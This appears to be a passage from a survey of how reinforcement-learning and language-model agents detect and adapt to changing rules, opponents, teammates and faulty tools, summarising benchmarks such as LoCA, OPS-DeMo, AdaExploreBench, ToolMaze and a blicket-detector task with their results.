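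When lava became safe to walk on, creating a shortcut, some exploration methods found it and others never did. An agent that has learned to avoid lava gets no evidence that the lava is now harmless, just as an agent that always uses the tile never learns that the key works again.

Balloch also built WorldCloner, an agent that describes its environment with explicit rules, such as the conditions under which a key opens a door. If something happens that the rules didn't predict, WorldCloner can widen a rule's conditions, or split the rule and add a new one for the exception. It then uses the corrected rules to simulate the new environment and retrain its policy. Balloch compared it with PPO, which has no model of the world, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural network model and trains its policy on imagined experience. The results are averages over three runs:

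| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Second to adapt | First to adapt | Last to adapt |
| Lava becomes safe | First to adapt | Never found the shortcut | Second to adapt |
| Lava becomes harmful | Tied for first | Tied for first | Did not fully recover |

No method was best every time, so a ranking based on one kind of change wouldn't have predicted the rankings for the others. Like the earlier NovGrid result for PPO, these comparisons measure retraining over many episodes, not recovery within one.

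### When a local change should alter the whole plan

An agent may learn that something has changed in one place and still fail to change its plans elsewhere. For example, an agent that finds out at the door that keys no longer work should also stop fetching keys. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability with an improved version of an earlier design, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

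The environment has two goals. At first, goal 1 pays 4 and goal 2 pays 2, so from most places the agent should go to goal 1. A small zone surrounds goal 1, and an agent that enters it can't leave until the episode ends. The test has two main phases:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment.
2. The reward for goal 1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only inside the zone around goal 1, so it sees the new reward but gets no fresh experience of anywhere else.

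During both phases, the tester regularly pauses learning and runs the agent from starting points everywhere. To pass, the agent has to switch to heading for goal 2 when it starts outside the zone. It has the information it needs because it learned about goal 2 in the first phase.

Wan and colleagues tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier agent that also plans with a learned neural network model, on a simulated robot arm. Neither adapted well. The reason depended on what the agent did with its stored experience:

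- When DreamerV2 kept its old data, it continued to overestimate the reward at goal 1, because many of its training examples still showed the old reward.
- When the researchers cleared the old data, DreamerV2 learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This is known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

PlaNet showed a similar pattern. A related choice arose for Yang's walking robot after gravity changed, and the better option depended on the size of the change. In LoCA, neither keeping all the old data nor discarding all of it works, because the agent needs to discard the old data about goal 1 and keep the old data about goal 2.

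An accurate model isn't enough either. Wan and colleagues compared three simple agents in a small grid world. All three learned equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. Another updated its estimates only for the cell it was in, so its plans for the rest of the grid never took account of the new reward. The third predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep behaving as it had before the change.

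Wan and colleagues did find a method that worked on a harder task, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Their *adaptive linear Dyna* uses a simpler model, in which learning about one situation affects predictions for only a few others, and it plans for places it has visited. It came close to the best possible return after the change. When they replaced the simple model with neural networks, the method performed poorly again, even with the best settings they could find.

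LoCA changes the reward between phases of training and gives agents a long time to learn from the change, so slow recovery does not explain the poor results for DreamerV2 and PlaNet. Without new data from outside the zone, more training might not have helped, and in the neural version of Dyna it eventually erased what the agent had learned about goal 2.

### Comparing the two routes

The experiments differ most in where the change falls and how long recovery takes:

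| Experiment | What adapts | When the change comes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* | Hidden state | During a run | Over the next flips, but incomplete with a broken joint |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Use of the context window | Between episodes | Almost complete, over many episodes |
| Nagabandi and colleagues | Model weights, reset at every step | During a run, in simulation | In less than a second |
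| Balloch | Weights, and rules in WorldCloner | After a long period of training | Through further training, if at all |
| Wan and colleagues | Weights of a model and policy | Between phases of training | Poor for PlaNet and DreamerV2 |

Only the robot hand and the simulated robots of Nagabandi and colleagues show recovery within one episode. Both get useful evidence at almost every step, so an agent that has to walk 30 steps to test a key may not recover as quickly.

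An agent that adapts through memory can also learn more from the same data. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) compared a transformer with fixed weights against two agents that trained from scratch on the same experience of each new environment. The transformer did better, even in places that didn't appear in the data, probably because its earlier training had taught it what such environments are usually like. That advantage should shrink as new environments differ more from those it trained on. Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on grids 3 to 5 tiles wide and tested it on grids 6 to 7 tiles wide, where it still improved with experience but had limited success.

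Continued training is more flexible in principle, since an agent can learn a rule unlike any it has met. It also lets the agent keep what it has learned when its memory resets. In Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026), *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, simulated robots that kept their learned controllers from one round to the next finished their tasks at a lower average cost. But after a change in the environment, robots could fail along the way and still end with a high success rate.

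Agents forget differently depending on how they adapt. A context window eventually runs out of space, and a hidden state can lose details. OpenAI noticed that the real robot hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after getting stuck for a while on turning one face, perhaps because its memory of how to flip the cube had faded. Agents that update their weights can lose knowledge permanently, as in the LoCA tests, unless they restore saved weights.

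An agent with fixed weights can still need a lot of computation. A recurrent network does the same amount of computation at every step, but the computation in a standard transformer grows with the square of its context length. Nagabandi and colleagues' real six-legged robot had to update its model and make a new plan at every step. It was too small to do this on board, so a separate computer did the calculations and sent it commands by radio ten times a second.

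## Opponents and teammates who change their strategy

Another player may change strategy because the agent relies on the old one, whereas a key breaks whether or not the agent relies on it. An opponent that keeps losing has a reason to try something else, and a deceptive one may lose on purpose for a while so that the agent learns the wrong lesson. Players can also go back to an earlier strategy.

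### A guard and two doors

Suppose an agent picks one of two doors in each of 20 rounds, and a guard blocks one of the doors. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it gets through and 0 if it doesn't. The guard blocks the left door for the first 12 rounds and the right door for the last 8.

The best response to the guard's first strategy is to go right in every round. An agent that keeps doing this earns 12 points and loses every round after the switch. A cautious agent that chooses a door by coin toss in each round earns 10 on average, whatever the guard does. That is 2 points fewer than the fixed agent earns against this guard, and it would be 10 fewer if the guard never switched. The coin-tossing agent would do better than the fixed agent only if the guard switched after fewer than ten rounds. A third agent starts on the right and changes doors whenever it finds one blocked. It loses only the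 first round after the switch and earns 19.

The third agent does so well because this guard pays no attention to it. Other guards might:

| Guard | Always goes right | Changes doors when blocked | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks left throughout | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Switches to the right door after round 12 | 12 | 19 | 10 |
| Blocks left first, then the door the agent used last | 1 | 10 | 10 |
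| Knows the agent's method and predicts its choice | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A guard that always blocks the door the agent used last is following a single rule, but an agent that looks only at the doors will see the blocked door keep changing. An agent that worked out the rule could alternate between two doors and get through every time.

Deception helps the guard when some rounds are worth more than others. If each of the last 8 rounds is worth 10 points, the guard can let the agent win the first 12 rounds and then start predicting the agent's choices. Both predictable agents end up with 12 points, while choosing by coin flip earns 46 on average.

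Remembering an old strategy helps little when there are only two doors, but it can help more when there are ten. Suppose the guard leaves one of ten doors open, then switches to a different one. An agent that tries the other doors in random order wastes five rounds on average. If the guard has gone back to an earlier door and the agent tries that door first, the agent wastes only one round.

Opponents that react also complicate scoring. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that the standard definition of regret, the shortfall from the best single choice in hindsight, is inadequate when an adversary adapts during play. For example, when the agent always goes right, the guard that follows it blocks the right door in 19 rounds. Judging by that record, always going left would have earned 19. But if the agent had always gone left, the guard would have stayed at the left door and the agent would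 have earned nothing. To learn how another agent would have done, a tester has to play the game again.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five groups by how they handle changes in other players' strategies. The two simplest groups ignore the changes or forget old data. The other three respond to a particular kind of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about what the opponent believes. In the table, the agent that always goes right ignores changes, and the one that changes doors when blocked forgets everything but the last round. Flipping a coin is the best reply to an opponent that wants the agent to earn as little as possible.

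### Restarting, or keeping a library

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes three earlier methods that model the opponent, including MDP-CL and DriftER. MDP-CL starts with no model, learns one during play and compares it with the opponent's current behaviour. If the two no longer match, it learns a new model. It doesn't store the old one, so it has to relearn a strategy if the opponent returns to it. DriftER also checks whether the opponent's behaviour has drifted from its model. It explores using R-max, an algorithm that treats rarely tried actions as if they gave the maximum reward.

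BPR+ keeps a library of strategies and a response to each. It uses Bayes' rule and the total reward it has received to update its belief about which strategy it faces.

For example, suppose the library contains a left guard, who blocks the left door 90% of the time and the right door otherwise, and a right guard, who does the reverse. The agent is 99% sure that it faces the left guard. It goes right in all ten rounds of a match and gets through only three times. This result is 6,561 times as likely against the right guard as against the left, so the agent's estimate of the probability that it faces the right guard rises from 1% to 98.5%.

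Suppose the guard changes sides halfway through the game. The agent then gets through five times on average. A score of five is equally likely against either guard, so it leaves the belief at 1%. A method that sees only the final score can therefore miss a switch in the middle of a game. According to Mridul and colleagues, all three methods assume that an opponent keeps the same strategy for several episodes. They are designed for changes between games and keep memory from one game to the next.

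Similar assumptions are common in *ad hoc teamwork*, where an agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar partners without coordinating beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) explains that methods which sort partners into types usually assume that a partner's type never changes. If a partner switches to a type that the agent has almost ruled out, the agent may recover slowly or not at all, much like the agent with the jamming key. One remedy is to turn the likelihood of each type over time into an image-like pattern and use a neural network to detect change points in it.

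### Judging the other player action by action

Mridul and colleagues' own method, OPS-DeMo, can detect a switch in the middle of a game because it looks at single actions. It needs a bank of strategies that the other player might use, and a response to each that it has trained in advance. After every action by the other player, it does the following:

1. For each strategy in the bank, it computes an error of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the strategy gives to the action.
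2. It subtracts an allowance for chance, α × e_f + (1 − α) × e_nf. Here e_f is the average error of a player who follows the strategy, e_nf is the average error of one who picks among the actions at random, and α sets how strict the test is.
3. It adds the result to a running error for that strategy, which can't go below zero or above a threshold.
4. If the strategy it currently assumes reaches the threshold, it changes to the one with the lowest running error and halves that error, so that it doesn't switch again too soon.

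For the left guard, e_f is 0.18 and e_nf is 0.5, so the allowance is 0.212 if α is 0.9. The running error falls by 0.112 each time the guard blocks the left door and rises by 0.688 each time it blocks the right one. With a threshold of 3, five consecutive blocks of the right door are enough to reject the left guard. The floor at zero works as it does in CUSUM. The ceiling helps when an old strategy returns, because a strategy's running error stops growing at 3 however long it goes unused.

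The method fails for a guard who chooses actions by tossing a coin. Every action has an error of 0.5 and the allowance is also 0.5, so the running error stays at zero. If the bank included this guard, OPS-DeMo would choose it at the first alarm and never switch away from it. Mridul and colleagues acknowledge this problem with strategies that spread their actions evenly and leave it for future work.

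One test of OPS-DeMo used a 10 × 10 grid where two predators try to catch two prey. The agent controls one predator. Its partner chases one prey for 100 steps and then switches to the other prey. (Researchers in this field often call any other player an "opponent", even a teammate.) Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, OPS-DeMo averaged 89.97 points per episode. An agent trained with PPO alongside the same switching partner averaged 60.14.

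In this test, a switch can fall within an episode but usually doesn't. Episodes last at most 40 steps, so at least 60% of them contain no switch. The true share is probably much higher, because the average reward near 90 suggests that episodes are short: catching both prey gives a reward of 100, and most steps before that subtract a point. The PPO agent also had no record of its partner's actions, so much of OPS-DeMo's lead may come from knowing which prey the partner is chasing, whether or not the partner has just switched strategies. The bank also held exactly the two strategies that the partner used.

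### Partners who never change

An agent must form a view of its partner before it can revise that view. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers with fixed weights can work out how a partner behaves. In their cooking game, two players with limited views prepare and deliver dishes. The transformers learned from records of play with 80 RL-trained partners and were then tested with partners that followed hand-written rules. Each partner kept the same strategy for all 100 episodes.

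Algorithm distillation averaged 8.1 points per episode across partners and familiar kitchens. A second method, which learns to predict an expert's action from the record so far, averaged 7.4, the same as an agent that acted at random. Scores stayed flat over the 100 episodes. In one kitchen, with the least helpful partners, the two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4 while the random agent scored 0, so they were hindering their partners. Neither longer context windows nor showing the agent its partner's actions consistently improved scores, and larger models helped only modestly.

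This is a poor result for rule identification and says nothing directly about revision, since no partner ever switched.

*ReCollab* (2025) also keeps partners fixed, but only for one episode at a time. Its agent identifies a new partner within the episode by watching it for 20 steps and classifying it with a language model, then plays the matching response.

### Opponents and partners who change between games

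In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues made simulated robots wrestle under sumo rules. Each round had three bouts of 500 steps. After every round, a slightly better-trained version of the opponent took over, so the agent had to keep adapting to a stronger opponent.

Their method prepares the agent for the next opponent. It starts from weights θ and adjusts them using bouts against the current version:

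φ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss against the current version).

Training chooses θ and the step size α so that the adjusted weights φ do well against the opponent's *next* version. In practice, the method takes three of these adjustment steps. During a test, it reuses up to 75 stored bouts, so the agent can draw on its experience of the last 25 versions.

In most match-ups, agents using this method raised their win rates within about 100 bouts, while agents using the alternatives often got worse. The opponents had practised for 90 bouts between versions, and the agents had only three bouts to adapt. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues allowed more than 50 bouts per round, ordinary continued training became competitive with the new method, which hardly improved with the extra data, probably because it was limited to three steps.

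These opponents improved on a preset schedule, whatever the agent did. In a separate tournament, 105 agents played in random pairs and could adapt to one another over 100 rounds. Agents with the new method earned higher skill ratings than comparable agents without it, which is some evidence that the method also works against opponents that react.

None of this shows adaptation during a bout, because the opponent changed only between rounds. The comparison with RL² is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers cleared RL²'s memory whenever the opponent's version changed. RL² therefore never had to discard outdated evidence and could not use what it had learned about the previous version.

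*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the agent's memory when its partner changes. The agent, PACE, cooks with a partner who handles only the ingredients of one preferred recipe out of nine. A wall hides part of the kitchen, so PACE has to move to see what its partner is doing. During training, PACE earns a bonus for behaving in ways that reveal who its partner is. With stable partners, its success rate over five episodes was 0.553, compared with 0.173 for a version trained without the bonus.

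In the switching test, a new partner took over after five of ten episodes, and the agent was not told. PACE's success rate was 0.435. A generalist, a recurrent agent without PACE's training to identify partners, scored 0.120, about the same as its 0.111 with stable partners. The switch did not lower the generalist's success rate because it had never adapted to the first partner.

To help PACE handle the switch, Ma and colleagues added a hand-written rule that clears its history when the score drops far enough below the best so far. PACE needed this rule partly because its training partners never changed. It also summarises its history by averaging over episodes, so one episode with the new partner would count for only a sixth of the summary. If an episode counts only as a success or a failure, the rule clears the history after any failure that follows a success.

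An agent that cleared its memory at the right moment would in effect take the five-episode test twice, and should average about 0.553. The shortfall of 0.118 is therefore a rough measure of how much late detection and false alarms reduce the score. This is rule revision over a lifetime of ten episodes, but the detector checks the score only at the end of each episode, so it could not help the agent adapt within an episode if the partner changed halfway through.

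If the agent already knows how the other player has changed, it may be able to calculate a correction. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, describe the other player's behaviour with numbers κ, such as a driver's aggressiveness, and estimate how the best weights θ depend on them:

θ(new κ) ≈ θ(old κ) + S × (new κ − old κ).

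S measures how much the best weights move when κ changes a little. In a pursuit game, the corrected policy immediately earned more reward than the old one and was a better starting point for further training. But κ stays fixed within each game, and something else has to detect and measure the change.

### Teammates who change within a game

In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), five simulated characters carry a table, and one lets go and walks off while it is in the air. The other four spread out and keep carrying it. This change happens within an episode, but every character receives an up-to-date description of its team at every step, so none of them has to infer the change.

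In *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) do not tell agents what new strategy their teammates are using. In their foraging game, agents on a 6 × 6 grid gather food that they can only pick up together, and they see only the cells next to them. An episode lasts 25 steps. The program controls two agents, whose teammates are replaced every 5 to 8 steps with others that behave differently. The number of teammates can also change, which may sometimes reveal the switch.

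Fastap first groups possible teammates by behaviour, so that similar teams count as one type. A recurrent network then learns to turn the history of an episode into a short list of numbers that identifies the group. The network is trained to settle on this list quickly and to keep the lists of different groups far apart. It has access to the whole game during training, but each agent has only its own view during play, so the agents learn to approximate the list from their own views.

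The table compares Fastap with ODITS, an earlier method for working with unfamiliar teammates, and ESCP, a method for handling sudden changes designed for single agents. The score is the share of food collected, with harder items counting more.

| Steps between replacements | Fastap | ODITS | ESCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.404 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.567 | 0.487 | 0.556 |
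| 2 to 9 | 0.484 | 0.416 | 0.514 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.518 | 0.444 | 0.502 |
| Always 3 | 0.384 | 0.342 | 0.271 |

Fastap and ODITS score almost the same with fixed teammates. When teammates change every 5 to 8 steps, Fastap's score drops by 12% and ODITS's by 45%, which moves ODITS from second to fifth among the seven versions tested. This is the clearest case so far of two methods scoring alike under fixed rules but differing once the rules change mid-episode.

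The size of the difference is less certain. Changes every 6 or 7 steps are as frequent on average as changes every 5 to 8, but with changes every 6 or 7 steps, ODITS does much better and ESCP scores almost as high as Fastap. Several of the other scores vary widely between runs.

It's also unclear whether Fastap's teammates changed within training episodes. Zhang and colleagues say in their description of the algorithm that teammates stay fixed throughout each training episode, but their account of the experiments mentions changes every 5 to 8 steps during training. If teammates did stay fixed, an agent can learn to adapt to a change of teammate without training that includes one. Otherwise, Fastap was trained on the same schedule where its lead is largest.

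The scores cover whole episodes and the researchers report no recovery times, so we can't tell how many steps the agents need to adjust. Without an oracle's score, we also don't know how much of Fastap's drop from 0.642 to 0.562 was avoidable.

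## Language-model agents whose tools or rules change mid-task

A language-model agent does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, and reading the results. The calls and results build up in its context window. Its weights usually stay fixed during the task, so whatever it learns about a tool in that time has to come from this record.

Suppose an agent has scheduled ten meetings with a calendar tool, and the service behind the tool then breaks. The ten successes stay in the context window next to the first failure, and nothing marks them as out of date. Run and Ding warn about this kind of stale evidence. The window may also hold demonstrations, retrieved notes and summaries of older text. Summaries are a particular risk because they can keep the line "the calendar tool works" but drop the details that would show how old it is.

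Past experience can also make an agent explore less. In one example from *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a model that kept its earlier experience in context submitted an answer immediately in every attempt at the last task, while a version without that experience always queried the environment first. An agent that skips a familiar lookup saves time but can miss a change.

### A decision rule that changes without notice

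AdaExploreBench, the hidden-rule test by Wang and colleagues, has 256 episodes, each with 12 batches of 8 cases. In one episode, the agent supervises a factory schedule. For each work order, it can keep the current sequence, resequence the line, authorise overtime or move the work elsewhere. Each case lists eight inputs, of which three matter. The agent is given four ways the rule might combine them, such as a weighted sum, but is not told which one applies.

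Before each batch, the agent may run up to 16 probes. In each probe, the agent makes up a case and the environment returns the payoffs of all four actions. Probes don't affect the agent's earnings. After each batch, the agent sees the payoffs of the actions it chose. The environment then deletes the cases and choices from the context window but leaves the payoffs and all probe results.

The rule changes silently after batch 5, 6 or 7. The later cases are selected so that the new rule changes the best action in about half of them. An agent that misses the change will therefore still get many cases right, but its payoffs should fall.

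The main score is *calibrated accuracy*. It places each chosen action on a scale from the worst available payoff (0) to the best (1), averages over all cases, and compares the result p with the average b for random choices:

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

If random choices average 0.5 and the agent averages 0.8, its calibrated accuracy is 60%. The table also lists change recognition, the score for working out what had changed.

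| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Distinct probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 |

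The two weakest models had learned too little to lose much when the rule changed. The other six lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their pre-change level.

Agents gave exactly the same account of the rule before and after the change in 36% of episodes, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 66%. Across all models, agents identified 34% of the changes to which inputs mattered but only 11% of the reversals. A reversal counts as identified only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash worked out the whole change in only about a fifth of episodes.

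### What the ablations isolate

Wang and colleagues reran seven of the models, but not Gemini 3.8 Flash, under three altered conditions. The table gives the change in calibrated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Rule never changes | Past cases stay visible | Agent must probe before every batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +12.8 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
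| GPT-6 Luna | +6.0 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.1 | +15.9 | +2.0 |

Comparing against runs where the rule stays fixed measures the total drop in performance caused by the change. The headline average of 6.2 points excludes Qwen3.5-9B, and including it lowers the average to 5.3. The individual results also vary widely.

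Leaving past cases in the context window measures how much the agent loses by having to collect its own evidence. The rule still changes, but the agent can look back at every case it has answered, along with its choice and the payoff. This adds 9.4 points on average for the same six models, and 10.3 for all seven. Most of the models are evidently better at reasoning from evidence than at gathering it.

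Qwen3.8-27B performed worse with more evidence. It cut its probes from 42 per episode to 17 and almost stopped repeating old probes after the change. Wang and colleagues think it relied on outdated cases. This fits the numbers, but a stronger test would be to delete only the cases from before the change and check whether the model's performance recovers.

Compulsory probing tests whether agents explore too little. It tripled the number of probes GPT-6 Luna made but did not improve its score, and the average score across models barely changed. The choice of probes may matter more than their number, although the benchmark doesn't measure probe quality directly.

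Wang and colleagues say that GPT-6 Sol gains so little from a stable rule because it already performs close to its ceiling and is good at recognising changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sol is one of the six models that never got back to their earlier level after the rule changed. About half of the batches come after the change, so holding its earlier level throughout should have added at least about three points.

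Sol must therefore have been less accurate in the later batches of stable episodes than its results just before a change would suggest. It also made fewer probes in stable episodes, 57 compared with 99. Sol may investigate when its payoffs fall, but under a stable rule it may keep using an incomplete account of the rule and stop improving. Scores for each batch of the stable episodes would help to check this.

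### Tools that fail and tools that mislead

AdaExploreBench changes a decision rule, but the distinction between visible and hidden evidence also matters for tools. A tool can fail outright, for example by returning an error code, or it can return a normal-looking response with a wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. Without an error code, the agent has to notice the wrong value itself.

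In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare the two with ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that draw on 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults. Each fault is either an error or a wrong output, and either affects one call or lasts for the rest of the task.

Their *recovery rate* is the share of runs, among those that met the fault, in which the agent responded in a valid way. Depending on the task, this means trying again, using another tool or stopping because the task has become impossible. These are the averages over nine models that had a prompt warning them about tool failures:

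| Fault | Affects one call | Lasts for the rest of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong output | 28% | 18% |

A lasting error is hard to handle even when the agent can see it, because the agent has to find another route or recognise that none exists. Wrong outputs are harder still. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all the tools worked, 49% when one call returned an error, and about 6% when a tool gave a wrong output.

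The *recovery cost* measures wasted calls. If c is the number of calls the agent makes from the fault to the end of the task, and c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, the cost of a successful run is

1 − c*/c.

An agent that needs four calls and makes eight has a cost of 0.5, and a failed run has a cost of 1. The cost averaged above 0.7 when wrong outputs persisted. Runs that never reach the fault have a cost of zero, which lowers the average for an agent that gives up early. The recovery rate leaves those runs out, so the cost is easier to interpret alongside it.

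Recovery also improved more slowly with model size than ordinary performance did. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of task success but only 4.9 more points of recovery. The estimate is rough because it comes from only six models, from different families, but it gives little reason to expect that increasing model size alone will fix the problem.

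ToolMaze doesn't quite test rule revision, because each fault begins the first time the agent calls the tool. Training or the tool's description may lead the agent to expect the tool to work, but the agent has not seen it work in that task. ToolMaze would test rule revision if each tool worked a few times before breaking.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 300 broken-tool cases, each testing a single decision. The agent reads a record of a partly finished task in which an important tool has just returned an erroneous output, then chooses its next action. A substitute tool is available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78% of cases and GPT-5 in 76%. GPT-4o did so in 42%, and in another 46% it used some other tool for a different purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in 24% of cases.

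ToolMaze accepts a retry as a valid recovery from faults that affect only one call, whereas Sun and colleagues treat switching as the best response. In the puzzle with the key and the hammer, either choice could be right. A single decision also doesn't show whether an agent that retries would switch next or keep retrying.

### A confirmed rule that stops working

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) let the agent confirm a rule before they change it. They adapted the blicket detector, a machine that psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. The detector lights up when certain objects are on it. The agent places and removes five objects, then names the ones that matter and says whether the machine needs all of them or just one.

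At first the detector needs A and B together. After it has lit up a set number of times, the rule changes without notice. In the hardest version, the detector then needs C, D and E together, one of ten possible sets of three.

Alderete and colleagues at Amigo AI tested their own scaffolding on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It combines a four-stage plan (test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses, verify the answer) with a set of monitors. A smaller model reads the recent steps and scores whether a rule that used to work has stopped working. If the score is high enough, the agent gets a message that the rule appears to have changed and a new stage for investigating it.

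They ran 50 episodes with each version of the agent:

| Result | Model alone | With the plan | With the plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the detector lit up under the new rule | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct, if the detector did light up under the new rule | 73% | 94% | 95% |
| Correct in all episodes | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The plan helped agents find the new rule. It also led them to trigger the change more often, and many of the agents that triggered it then answered "A and B". The monitors mainly prevented this mistake, so agents needed both the plan and the monitors to improve their overall score.

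Alderete and colleagues describe the episodes in the top row as a trap, in which the agent answers before it has seen any evidence of the change. But they classify episodes by how often the detector lit up, so that row would also include an episode in which the agent tried A and B again, saw the detector stay dark and still answered "A and B". Some of these episodes may therefore be real failures to revise, which would explain how a monitor that checks for broken rules could prevent them.

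The scaffolding also benefited from a monitor that its designers wrote specifically for this kind of change. When the rule was stable but the detector worked only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. A monitor for unreliable detectors often fired in those episodes, but the agent had no good procedure for handling the noise.

### Noticing, exploring or acting

The blicket detector task is a clear example of an agent noticing the rule change and then exploring badly. When the model worked alone and saw the detector light up under the new rule, it got eight episodes wrong, naming all five objects each time. It had dropped "A and B" but couldn't narrow down the alternatives.

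In the factory example from AdaExploreBench, GPT-6 Sol ran the right experiment but misread the result. Before the rule changed, a rising production rate called for a milder action, and afterwards it called for a stronger one. Sol tried two probes that differed only in the production rate, and the payoffs shifted towards stronger actions as the rate rose. But Sol applied the old rule to a case with a sharply falling rate and moved the work elsewhere, which had the lowest payoff of the four actions. It still reported the old rule at the end of the episode.

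In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured these stages separately for agents that use a command line. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and broke an assumption behind its solution, for example by making a folder read-only. On their main set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%.

GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 81% of runs, diagnosed the problem in 79% and revised its strategy in 78%. Grok 4.20 recognised a difference about as often, in 80% of runs, but diagnosed the problem in 55% and revised its strategy in 47%. The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, which helped to build the tasks and labelled the stages, but Grok 4.20's drop after recognition is large.

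The folder is read-only from the start, so it contradicts what the agents learned to expect in training, not anything they observed earlier in the task. Even so, the results suggest that better detection alone would leave much of the problem unsolved for some models.

An agent can also act well without working out what has changed. GPT-5.5 did well in Ye's test because it tended to call several groups of tools at once. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, only 25% of its calls went to that group, but it completed the task on 87% of turns. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed it on 39%, because on most turns it didn't call the working group at all. Calling everything is a robust policy, like the fixed routine in the seven-cell row, but it requires extra calls.

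### Does a warning make the test easier?

Warning an agent that its tools may fail usually improves its success rate, sometimes by a lot. The warning in ToolMaze, which also explains how to recover from failures, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average success rate across the four faults from 26% to 46%. When the fault was a single wrong output, the rate rose from 7% to 43%. The model was evidently able to catch many of these errors but didn't look for them unprompted.

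However, Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in tasks with faults, so their results don't show whether it also makes agents distrust tools that work. That distrust would be an important drawback for someone deploying an agent.

Ye's prompt goes further by instructing the model to reuse the tool that worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scores each run by taking the share of calls that went to the reliable group after each switch and multiplying these shares, so two shares of 0.5 give a score of 0.25. The prompt raised GPT-5.5's average from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It barely helped the two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32).

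This advice suits Ye's test because reliable tools in it never fail by chance. The higher scores show that two of the models can follow a good policy, but not that they would have arrived at it without the advice.

The AdaExploreBench prompt includes a warning in every episode that the rule may change and that a batch with much worse results means the agent's rule is wrong or out of date. It also suggests more probing. GPT-6 Luna's unchanged accounts are more striking because it had been told what to look for. There was no condition without the warning, so we can't tell how much it helped the stronger models.

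Telling the agent exactly what has changed makes the task easier still. When Singh and colleagues described the changes in the task instructions, the models regained an average of 72% of their lost performance. The rest of the loss comes from the difficulty of acting under the new conditions, which remains even when the agent knows about them from the start.

Training may be a more lasting remedy than a warning. Singh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on a mixture of ordinary and altered tasks. It then succeeded on 28% of new altered tasks, compared with 11% after the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone, and it did about as well on ordinary tasks either way. This fits Run and Ding's advice that training data should include evidence that later stops being valid, although here the outdated expectations come from outside the task.

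### Models missing from the results

None of these benchmark results include the strongest models of late 2026. AdaExploreBench covers GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The newest models in the ToolMaze results are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Agent Planning Benchmark covers models from 2024 and 2025.

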